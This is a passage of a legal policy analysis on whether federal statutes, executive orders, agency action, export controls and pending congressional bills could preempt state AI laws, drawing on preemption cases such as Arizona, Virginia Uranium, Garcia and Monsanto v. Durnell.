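Nine months before *Garcia*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, which lay under private land in Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. Under the federal Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates radiation safety when companies mill the ore and store the radioactive waste, known as tailings, but it has no authority over mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had really banned mining because it feared the dangers of milling and tailings, which were for the federal government to regulate.

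Virginia won 6–3, but the six justices could not agree on an opinion. Gorsuch wrote the lead opinion, joined by Thomas and Kavanaugh. Ginsburg wrote separately for herself, Sotomayor and Kagan.

Gorsuch argued that a court deciding a field preemption claim should generally ask what a state did, not why, and he cited *Arizona* as an example. If motives mattered, state legislators might have to testify about their votes. Courts might also uphold a law in one state and strike down an identical law in another because they disagreed about what the legislators wanted.

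Gorsuch was equally wary of asking what Congress wanted. The company argued that the ban upset a balance Congress had struck between developing nuclear power and keeping it safe. Gorsuch replied that members of Congress vote for a bill for many reasons, some of them contradictory, and that the text is the compromise they managed to pass. A judge who enforces one broad goal behind a statute may undo that compromise. He wrote that preemption must not "elevate abstract and unenacted legislative desires above state law".

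Ginsburg agreed that the federal statute did not displace the ban, but she did not endorse these warnings. She thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went well beyond the case, and she saw little reason to question obstacle preemption when the company's claim failed under the existing test. Congress had not regulated the safety of private uranium mining, so it had struck no balance on that subject, and the federal government could acquire the site if it wanted the uranium. Federal control of a later stage, such as milling, also does not prevent a state from regulating an earlier one.

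Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Breyer and Alito, complained in dissent that the lead opinion had refuted "an argument that no one made". Everyone agreed that states could regulate the safety of uranium mining. The dispute was whether Virginia could use that power to regulate milling and tailings indirectly, and Roberts thought that the Atomic Energy Act prohibited state laws with that purpose and effect. SCOTUSblog's analysis also identified this question of pretext as the main disagreement. The same question could arise wherever a state controls one stage of an industry and the federal government controls another.

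Gorsuch's warning against unenacted purposes had only three votes, so lower courts do not have to follow it. In *Garcia*, Thomas again urged the Court to abandon obstacle preemption, and only Gorsuch joined him. But the warning suggests that the Section 5(C) argument might be weaker today. Gorsuch refused to extend a federal statute to something Congress "was well aware of but chose to leave alone", which is close to what Scalia had said about penalties for unauthorized workers. The *Garcia* majority also required any claim of implied preemption to rest on the text and structure of the federal statute. A challenger could still use the limits Congress wrote into the 1986 act, but the commission's report and the rejected bills would probably carry less weight than they did in 2012.

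### State crimes of illegal entry

Texas and several other states have since gone further than Arizona by making illegal entry a state crime. The Texas law, S.B. 4, dates from late 2023. It makes crossing into the state illegally a misdemeanor and allows officers to arrest people suspected of it (Texas Tribune, 2026). State magistrates must order people arrested for illegal entry to leave for Mexico, either instead of prosecution or after a conviction. Arizona's S.B. 1070 had no similar provision.

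The Biden administration challenged S.B. 4, and a federal trial court blocked it in 2024. In *United States v. State of Texas*, decided in July 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, agreed that federal law probably preempted it, with one judge dissenting. Texas had modeled its crimes on federal ones and provided a defense for people with federally granted lawful presence or asylum, but as with Section 3, matching federal law did not help. Bloomberg Government's *Texas’ Immigrant Arrest and Deportation Law Allowed by Court* summarizes the principle both courts applied, that states may help enforce federal immigration law but may not write their own.

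In April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit lifted the block on S.B. 4 without deciding whether federal law preempted it. The Trump administration had already dropped the federal government's challenge, and the court held that the remaining plaintiffs, which included nonprofit organizations, lacked standing, meaning that S.B. 4 had not injured them in a way that entitled them to sue.

Civil rights groups filed a class action on 4 May, and on 14 May the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2026) again blocked provisions of the law. It pointed out that the full appeals court had ruled only on standing, which left the district court's earlier reasoning on preemption untouched. FOX 4's *Texas can enforce controversial immigration law, US appeals court decides* (2026) reported that a Fifth Circuit panel suspended the new block on 29 May in an order with few details, over a dissent by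 Judge Southwick. Texas could then enforce the provisions, and there was no sign of a later ruling by early December. JURIST's *US federal appeals court clears way for Texas* noted that critics of the law still rely on *Arizona*.

Florida's SB 4-C took effect in February 2025 and created state crimes of illegal entry and reentry for adults. A federal trial court blocked it within three months. SCOTUSblog reported that the federal appeals court for Florida, the Eleventh Circuit, refused to suspend the block. The judges thought federal law probably preempted SB 4-C because the federal government has a longstanding interest in who enters the country and Congress has regulated the subject extensively. The Supreme Court also refused to suspend the block in July 2025, but it gave no explanation, so its refusal is only weak evidence of what the justices think of the law.

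Florida's lawyers have tried to narrow *Arizona* and rely more on *Garcia*. Two days before the Supreme Court refused the state's request, the Florida Attorney General (2025) cited *Garcia* in a filing supporting it. A brief from other states, filed by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), argued that field preemption does not apply and that Florida's law fits the federal scheme.

The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal in October 2025, and its judges did not seem convinced. CBS News reported that Judge Jordan said federal officials prosecute some illegal entries and handle others through civil removal, and asked how such a scheme could fail to occupy the field. Florida's lawyer said that the state was only deterring unlawful immigration, and that federal law was mainly concerned with whom to admit. According to Courthouse News, Judge Lagoa compared the situation to marijuana, which is still illegal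 under federal law although federal officials now seldom prosecute possession. The comparison helps Florida only if Congress has left both marijuana and entry open to state regulation. If Congress has occupied the field of entry, a state cannot regulate it merely because federal officials are prosecuting few people.

At least six other states had passed similar laws by the summer of 2025, according to Weaver in the Miami Herald. The ACLU of Florida, whose national organization represents the challengers, listed defeats for such laws in Oklahoma, Idaho, Iowa, Texas and Florida. In April 2026, ACLU's *Fifth Circuit Rules Challenge to Extreme Texas Immigration Law Must Be Dismissed* (2026) still described the courts that had ruled on preemption as unanimous. The ACLU has a stake in the litigation, but its count is consistent with the rulings described above, including the one in favor of Texas,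 which rested on standing rather than preemption.

Judge Ho's separate opinion in the Fifth Circuit's April case suggested a way around *Arizona* by treating S.B. 4 as an exercise of Texas's own "war power" (Arthur, 2026, *Full Fifth Circuit Nixes Block on Texas SB 4*). The Constitution allows a state to engage in war if it is actually invaded. If illegal immigration counted as an invasion, Texas could claim a constitutional power of its own, and *Arizona* would matter much less. The full court did not adopt this theory, which would be of little use to a state regulating an ordinary industry.

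A friendlier administration may not save these laws either. Federal officials now share many of the states' aims, but under *Garcia* their preferences are not law, so their approval cannot revive a state crime that a federal statute has displaced. Bloomberg Government considered the Texas case important enough for the Supreme Court to take up. Taking it would let the justices confirm, narrow or overrule *Arizona*, but they have not yet done so.

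### Monsanto v. Durnell

The Court is much more willing to find preemption when Congress has written it into a statute. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, Durnell had won in a Missouri court on the ground that Monsanto should have warned users of its weedkiller Roundup about cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

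The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto (Holland & Knight, 2026). The hard question, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026), was whether the EPA's approval of one company's label amounted to a federal "requirement". Justice Kavanaugh held that it did. Missouri law would have required a warning that the EPA did not require, so federal law preempted the claim.

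Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan joined the majority, while Gorsuch joined Justice Jackson's dissent. Thomas's vote is consistent with his position in *Arizona*, since he objects to preemption based on a statute's purposes, not to preemption that the statute spells out.

*Durnell* offers little guidance on implied preemption. The law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) describes it as an application of the statute's express clause. The decision matters because, under that clause, an agency's approval of a single label was enough to displace a state-law duty. Dechert, another law firm, expects the same reasoning to reach over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, whose federal statutes have similar clauses. An agency without such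 a clause would need a different argument to displace state law.

### Suncor v. Boulder County

A case still before the Court could instead extend preemption to a subject on which Congress has written no such clause. Legal Planet explains that Boulder County and the city of Boulder, in Colorado, sued oil companies under state law to recover some of their rising costs from heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. Colorado's highest court let the suit continue. The companies say that state law cannot govern harm from greenhouse gases released all over the world. They argue that the structure of the Constitution makes pollution across state and national borders a federal matter, and they also rely on the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution.

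The Supreme Court heard the Boulder climate case on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reported that the Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). In *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, Ford (2026) thought the justices were divided over how to resolve the case. According to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*, the justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution itself bars such suits, although they questioned whether the suits could succeed.

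The Court had not ruled by early December. Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* expects a decision before July 2027. That decision may not address preemption, because the justices also asked whether they have jurisdiction while the case is unfinished in Colorado's courts. If they reach the main question, the grounds will matter as much as the result. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would show how the Court now infers preemption from a particular statute. The effects would reach further if the Court relied on the Constitution's structure, since many activities, including the sale of software, have effects across state lines. Challengers could then argue that a subject is inherently federal even where Congress has passed no relevant statute.

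### General precedent or immigration case

Lawyers can therefore read *Arizona* in two ways. On the broader reading, it remains good law on implied preemption for every subject. The Court has kept both the field test and the obstacle test, and in *Garcia* it distinguished *Arizona* on its facts without questioning it. In *Virginia Uranium*, Gorsuch treated *Arizona* as an ordinary example of field preemption alongside non-immigration cases. Most of the reasoning on Section 5(C) also does not concern foreign relations.

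On the narrower reading, *Arizona* is mainly an immigration case. The recent challenges that succeeded under it were to state laws on illegal entry, where judges can point to a strong federal interest and a detailed federal code. The defendants in *Garcia* were immigrants too, but *Arizona* did not help them when the state relied on a general law against fraud. The challenger in *Virginia Uranium* also lost, even though the case involved one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country.

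The broader reading is right about the legal tests, but the narrower one is a better guide to who is likely to win. A court considering a state law on another subject still has to ask whether Congress occupied the field and whether the state law obstructs a federal scheme. But it will probably require firmer evidence than the *Arizona* majority did, and it should give little weight to the current administration's wishes. A challenger who relies on the Section 5(C) holding should therefore be ready to show, from the federal statute itself, that Congress meant to bar states from regulating what it left unregulated.

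## Finding a federal law that can displace a state AI law

The first step is to name the federal statute or valid regulation that might displace the state AI law. It need not mention AI; federal aviation law, for example, could displace a state rule on software that flies aircraft. But a federal policy alone is not enough, because without a statute Congress has neither occupied a field nor set a purpose that the state law could obstruct.

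Congress has passed no general AI statute, so people who object to state AI laws usually point to executive action. The main candidates are two executive orders, the agencies' work under them, and a Commerce Department directive that made the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order objects to "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls on Congress to replace them with one light national standard. Until Congress does so, it directs federal officials to act against the most burdensome state laws.

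The order preempts nothing by itself, and its closing provisions require officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so it gives no agency any new power. The law firm Ropes & Gray also notes that, according to the order's own text, the country still needs a national standard, which makes it hard to say what federal standard the state laws conflict with.

Section 3 of the order told the attorney general to create the AI Litigation Task Force, and Attorney General Bondi did so on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The order suggests the task force could sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". It does not identify the regulations, and the attorney general's judgment that a state law is unlawful does not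 displace that law.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, expected the task force to find few good preemption cases, because companies would already have sued if a federal regulation clearly displaced a state AI law that was expensive to follow. xAI later sued, and the Justice Department took its side against both Colorado and Minnesota. In November the department announced another AI task force, which will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

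Section 4 of the order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026. The list was to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A leaked draft of the order had criticized California's SB 53 by name, but the signed version names only Colorado's law. Bullock thought the administration would probably still target SB 53 and similar transparency laws, though the change made this less certain.

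Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or announced any of the three items due on 11 March: the Commerce list, a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and, presumably, a notice on broadband money, which had the same deadline. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose 90-day deadline runs from publication of the list. Even a published list would only record the department's opinion of state laws, so a company could not refuse to obey a law just because Commerce had called it onerous.

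Section 8 of the order asked two presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House published its recommendations in March. The order told the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. Bullock points out that these exceptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force may still sue over a child-safety law.

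### Grant conditions

Bullock thinks Section 5 has the most potential to affect state legislation, because it threatens states' federal funding. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a $42.45 billion program to extend high-speed internet access. In June 2025 the federal agency that runs it withdrew its approval of all the spending states had planned for purposes other than building networks. By one estimate this "non-deployment" money will come to more than $21 billion. The order makes states with laws on the Commerce list ineligible for this money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants, such as requiring a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

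A state that gives up an AI law to keep a federal grant does so by agreement. Federal law has not displaced the state law, and a state that declines the money can keep enforcing it. The legal dispute is then about whether the agency may attach the condition. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that Congress must have authorized the condition, which must also relate to the program's purpose and be clear enough for states to make an informed choice.

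A recent case suggests how a court might apply these rules. In November 2025 a federal trial court in Rhode Island held that the Department of Transportation had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause by trying to make its grant recipients help enforce federal immigration law. States could make similar arguments about BEAD. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money, and a transparency rule for AI developers seems unlikely to interfere with laying cable.

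But the BEAD statute makes such a suit harder. It exempts the agency's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency decisions. In suits under the BEAD statute itself, courts can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that the agency acted entirely outside the statute, but courts seldom accept this argument. Bullock concludes that it is uncertain who would win.

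The threat may stop state AI laws even without a court ruling. *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) describes a Utah bill that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. The bill won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. The paper also describes an Arizona proposal to label misleading AI-generated media, which stalled after the president signed the order. Ko and Stroud say only that the order may be part of the explanation. They took part in early discussions of the proposal, so they knew it firsthand but were hardly neutral.

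States have kept passing many AI laws, so the order probably has not stopped them generally. Ko and Stroud answer that the total may hide a narrower effect on laws aimed at AI developers. That is plausible, but two stalled proposals are weak evidence for it. In any case, the pressure may affect whether a state keeps a law it has already enacted, but it has no bearing on whether the law is valid.

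### When an agency rule preempts

Sections 6 and 7 of the order come closer to real preemption, because they call for two agencies to act under statutes Congress passed. Congress may have given an agency the necessary power expressly or by implication, but a challenger should be able to cite both a binding rule and the part of the statute that authorizes it.

Courts have become stricter about that authority. They used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since 2024 they have decided for themselves what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Bullock thinks these changes make it much harder to find new powers in an old statute than it was ten years ago.

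#### The FCC's disclosure standard

Section 6 calls for the FCC, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The standard would probably target laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A binding disclosure rule would be the most direct threat to those laws if the FCC had the power to issue one.

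The order does not say where that power would come from. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was looking at whether the Communications Act provides it. Section 253 of the act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent a company from providing a telecommunications service, but an AI model is not a telecommunications service. A telephone company might have an argument if a state AI law kept it from offering calls, but that would not help an AI developer who objects to publishing a safety plan.

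The theory has found little support even among people who want preemption. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preempting state AI laws, who studied the FCC's powers and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge largely agreed. The Biden administration had also tried to make frontier developers report to the government, but it acted through the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act. Bullock knows of no comparable power for the FCC.

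#### The FTC's policy statement

The FTC theory at least starts from a statute that applies to AI companies, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The administration seems to argue that some state laws against algorithmic discrimination force developers to change a model's accurate answers, and that giving customers the changed answers deceives them. On this view, a company cannot obey both state and federal law. If a state actually ordered companies to deceive their customers, this would be a respectable claim of conflict preemption.

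Such a state law is hard to find. The order's example was Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. That act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. Bullock therefore argues that the act could have required an untruthful answer only if some other valid law already did. A false output also isn't necessarily deceptive under the FTC Act. The FTC has to show that something material was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and a company can often avoid misleading consumers by explaining how its product works.

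There is also little sign that Congress meant the FTC Act to displace state consumer law. States enforce their own consumer protection statutes alongside it, and Ropes & Gray notes that the FTC regularly works with the states. As far as Bullock could tell, the agency had never used the Act's ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the agency had even suggested that selling a racially biased algorithm could violate the Act.

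By the end of November 2026, the FTC had put a policy statement out for comment. Even a final version would ordinarily not preempt state law by itself, because a policy statement only explains how the agency reads the law. Companies could cite it in court, but a judge would still have to decide whether the FTC Act conflicts with the state law. Transparency laws for frontier models seem fairly safe from this theory, since publishing a safety plan does not require a developer to change a model's answers.

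### The voluntary testing framework of June 2026

Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

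The framework is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. According to the legal publication Just Security, the president could not have imposed licensing without relying on a statute, and this order relies on none. The order also has no provision about displacing state AI laws.

The airbag rule in the Honda case was a regulation under a federal safety statute, but the choice that the framework leaves to AI developers comes only from the president's order. The case therefore does not support a challenger's argument that a state law making federal testing compulsory would defeat a federal decision to leave developers a choice.

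A state law is also hard to compare with a framework that the public cannot read. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The AI Now Institute reported that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would see the details. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

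### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the June order, the Commerce Department took a more forceful step. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

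Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the government had partly lifted the ban by 27 June. The government removed the rest a few days later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system and argues that the administration took control of these releases without explicit authority from Congress.

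Export controls nonetheless have a better claim to preempt state law than either executive order. Congress authorized the executive branch to restrict exports, mainly in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a valid restriction under that act is federal law. It is less certain whether the act allowed this directive. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), written by a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as unprecedented.

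If the directive was valid, then while it was in force a state could not have required Anthropic to keep serving foreign nationals, because the company could not have obeyed both governments. But the directive only restricted who could use two particular models, so Anthropic could have followed it and still published a safety plan or reported an incident to California. The government has since lifted the controls, so even that narrow conflict no longer exists. A broader claim would depend on whether export control law occupies a whole field, which is a separate question.

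The government's approval of GPT-5.6 does not help a developer much either. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the effect of the EPA's approval of the Roundup label depended on an express preemption clause, and no similar statute covers the release of AI models. OpenAI may have been prudent to agree to a government request, but that agreement would be a poor defense against a state law.

### Presidential discretion as a source of preemption

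*Arizona* gives some support to a lawyer arguing that executive policy can displace state law, because the majority worried that state prosecutions under Section 3 could frustrate federal policies. In his 2012 article on the case, *The Unitary Executive's Enforcement Discretion as a Limit on Federalism*, Roderick Hills, a law professor at New York University, reasoned that these policies had to be the president's rather than Congress's, because Arizona was punishing only what Congress had already forbidden.

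Hills found the same thing in the Section 6 holding. No statute required federal officials to spare the veteran or the student in the majority's example. The criteria came from guidance such as a June 2011 memorandum by the director of ICE. Hills thought the majority had weak evidence of what Congress wanted, and that the decision really depended on a presumption that the president should control matters involving foreign relations.

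A defender of the December order could build on this by arguing that if an ICE memorandum could help override a state's arrest powers, a formal order signed by the president should carry some weight. AI also affects foreign relations. The order describes a race with "adversaries", and the government has treated access to the strongest models as a matter of national security. A foreign government that wants to discuss AI risks may well prefer to deal with Washington rather than with fifty states. This is probably the best argument available without a federal AI statute to cite.

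The main reply is that the discretion *Arizona* protected came from the immigration statutes. Those statutes covered the decisions that Arizona's police had taken over, even if Hills is right that they said little about excluding the states. No statute gives the president similar discretion over what AI developers must test or disclose. A lawyer arguing for preemption must also answer *Kansas v. Garcia*, in which the majority refused to treat enforcement priorities as law.

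State AI laws also differ from the laws Hills was writing about. He was mostly concerned with states that enforce *federal* standards more strictly than the president wants. A state transparency law sets its own standard, and there is no federal rule for the state to enforce too strictly.

A connection with foreign affairs is not always enough either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which Hills discusses, President Bush had issued a memorandum telling Texas courts to carry out an International Court of Justice decision about Mexican nationals who had been denied contact with their consulate. The Supreme Court called the national interests "plainly compelling" but refused to let the memorandum override Texas's procedural rules, because Congress had not authorized it. If that memorandum could not displace state law, it is hard to see how an order about the domestic regulation of AI companies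 could.

There are exceptions. Hills points to *United States v. Belmont* (1937), in which the Court let an agreement between the president and the Soviet government override property rights under New York law, although Congress had passed no statute approving the agreement. A formal agreement with another country about AI might therefore raise a harder question than the December order, which is addressed only to federal officials.

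Hills himself wanted courts to read *Arizona* narrowly because he saw a danger to Congress. When a president declines to enforce a federal statute, state enforcement can show Congress what its agent has left undone. A president who can shut out the states removes that check. Hills thought the decision was easiest to defend as protection for immigrants, who are especially exposed to abuse by officials, and AI companies are hardly in the same position. Extending presidential discretion to state AI laws would also harm Congress by letting the president impose alone the kind of preemption that Congress twice declined to enact in 2025.

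### The dormant commerce clause

A challenger who cannot name a federal statute may still turn to the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Unlike preemption, it applies even when Congress has done nothing. It mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that large effects on producers elsewhere were not enough to strike down a California animal welfare law. Challengers to AI laws therefore prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows courts to strike down a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks the best-known frontier AI laws would probably survive both tests,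 since they do not favor local developers and courts usually leave the weighing of safety benefits to legislatures. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that companies can now adapt online services to each state. That argument is weaker for duties that concern the model itself, because a developer cannot easily train one version for California and another for Texas. Even so, the challenger would have to prove that the burden was clearly excessive, and a duty to publish a safety plan the company already has would probably not qualify.

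## Reading what a federal AI bill says about state law

An act of Congress could give challengers to state AI laws the federal law they now lack, and its provisions on state law are the place to start reading. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September.

The clause in a federal AI bill that forbids states to regulate something has to be read with the rest of the bill. Definitions elsewhere fix what the clause's main words mean and can widen a modest-looking prohibition. A savings clause may make exceptions, which can remove most of the prohibition, and some bills add an expiry date, or sunset. Even a state law that the clause does not prohibit may face a claim of implied preemption.

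### The licensing exception in Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting

*Whiting*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, shows how much state law an exception can preserve. The 1986 immigration act bars states from penalizing employers of unauthorized workers except through "licensing and similar laws", and the case depended on that exception. Under a 2007 Arizona law, state courts could suspend the business licenses of an employer that knowingly hired unauthorized workers, and could permanently revoke them after a second violation. Arizona defined "license" broadly enough to include a company's articles of incorporation.

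The Chamber of Commerce argued that this was not a licensing law because Arizona only took licenses away and did not grant them. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 5–3 majority, relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. He reasoned that a law that suspends and revokes licenses is a licensing law, and that articles of incorporation are at least similar to licenses. Arizona could therefore put an employer out of business by revoking its licenses, even though it could not fine the employer.

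Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Congress could not have wanted that, and he would have limited the exception to licensing systems that concern employment itself, such as those for firms that recruit farm workers. His reading fits the purpose of the 1986 act rather well, but Congress did not write that limit into the text. An AI statute could create the same problem if it exempts "generally applicable" laws or laws on "deployment" from preemption without defining those terms tightly. States would draft their laws to fit the exception, and courts might well uphold them.

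### The main proposals

The 2025 moratorium, the broadest proposal, would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except those that make AI easier to deploy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its supporters cut the period from ten years to five before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. When supporters tried again with the defense bill, a group of lawmakers objected in a letter published by the Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, calls a state-by-state patchwork inefficient but says state laws can't "simply be replaced with nothing", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*.

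The White House recommendations of March 2026 contain no operative clause for a court to apply.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would replace some state law with federal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office describes it as preempting state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The operative wording, in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) from Trahan's office, is slightly different. For three years, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, the largest frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents, and pay licensed private auditors to examine them twice a year.

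Trahan's office preferred to describe some of this as "federalizing" state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still sue developers for breaking the federal rules on audits. But a state could not sue while the U.S. attorney general was already suing over the same violation, and a later federal suit would put the state's on hold. The state would have to wait for the federal suit to finish, even if its attorney general thought that suit too weak.

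On 23 July, the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause covers three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the narrower scope won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the breadth of the June draft.

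The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan leaves unclear whether the ban on "new substantive obligations" covers existing state laws and whether it expires. The word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. It gives no expiry date, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the June summary also omitted the audit requirement's expiry after three years. A compliance officer should check both points in the enacted text.

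Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but it is not yet clear which ones because the negotiators had not published the text.

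| Proposal | State law displaced | State law saved | Federal duty in its place | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Generally applicable laws and laws that facilitate AI | None | Ten years, later cut to five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | State AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy | Under the December 2025 order: child safety, data centers, a state's own use of AI | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Advice, not a bill |
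| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | General laws, common-law remedies, laws on activities upon or after deployment | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed audits | Three years | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state procurement and use | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, federal emergency orders | No expiry in the official summary | Before House committees in September |
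| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished | Duty to design against catastrophic risk; federal power to block releases | Unpublished | Under negotiation |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the House bill as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. Even with that support, the bill may not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and Republicans no longer chair the committees that handle it.

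The midterm elections probably make a bare moratorium less likely, given how Democrats such as Lieu talk about it. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. A federal standard would almost certainly need Republican votes, so Republicans are likely to ask for preemption in return. Smith does not expect the elections to end the patchwork of state laws.

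### What counts as "development"

The June draft is no longer the sponsors' current proposal, but it is the fullest example of a clause that depends on the difference between developing a model and deploying it, and a later bill could easily reuse the wording. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists where to draw the line between the two as one of the draft's open questions.

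The draft defines development as whatever a developer does "with respect to an artificial intelligence model prior to its deployment". This includes setting the goals of training, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a particular purpose) becomes the developer of the new version. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model to read medical notes would therefore be a developer, and a state rule on how hospitals fine-tune such models might count as a rule on development.

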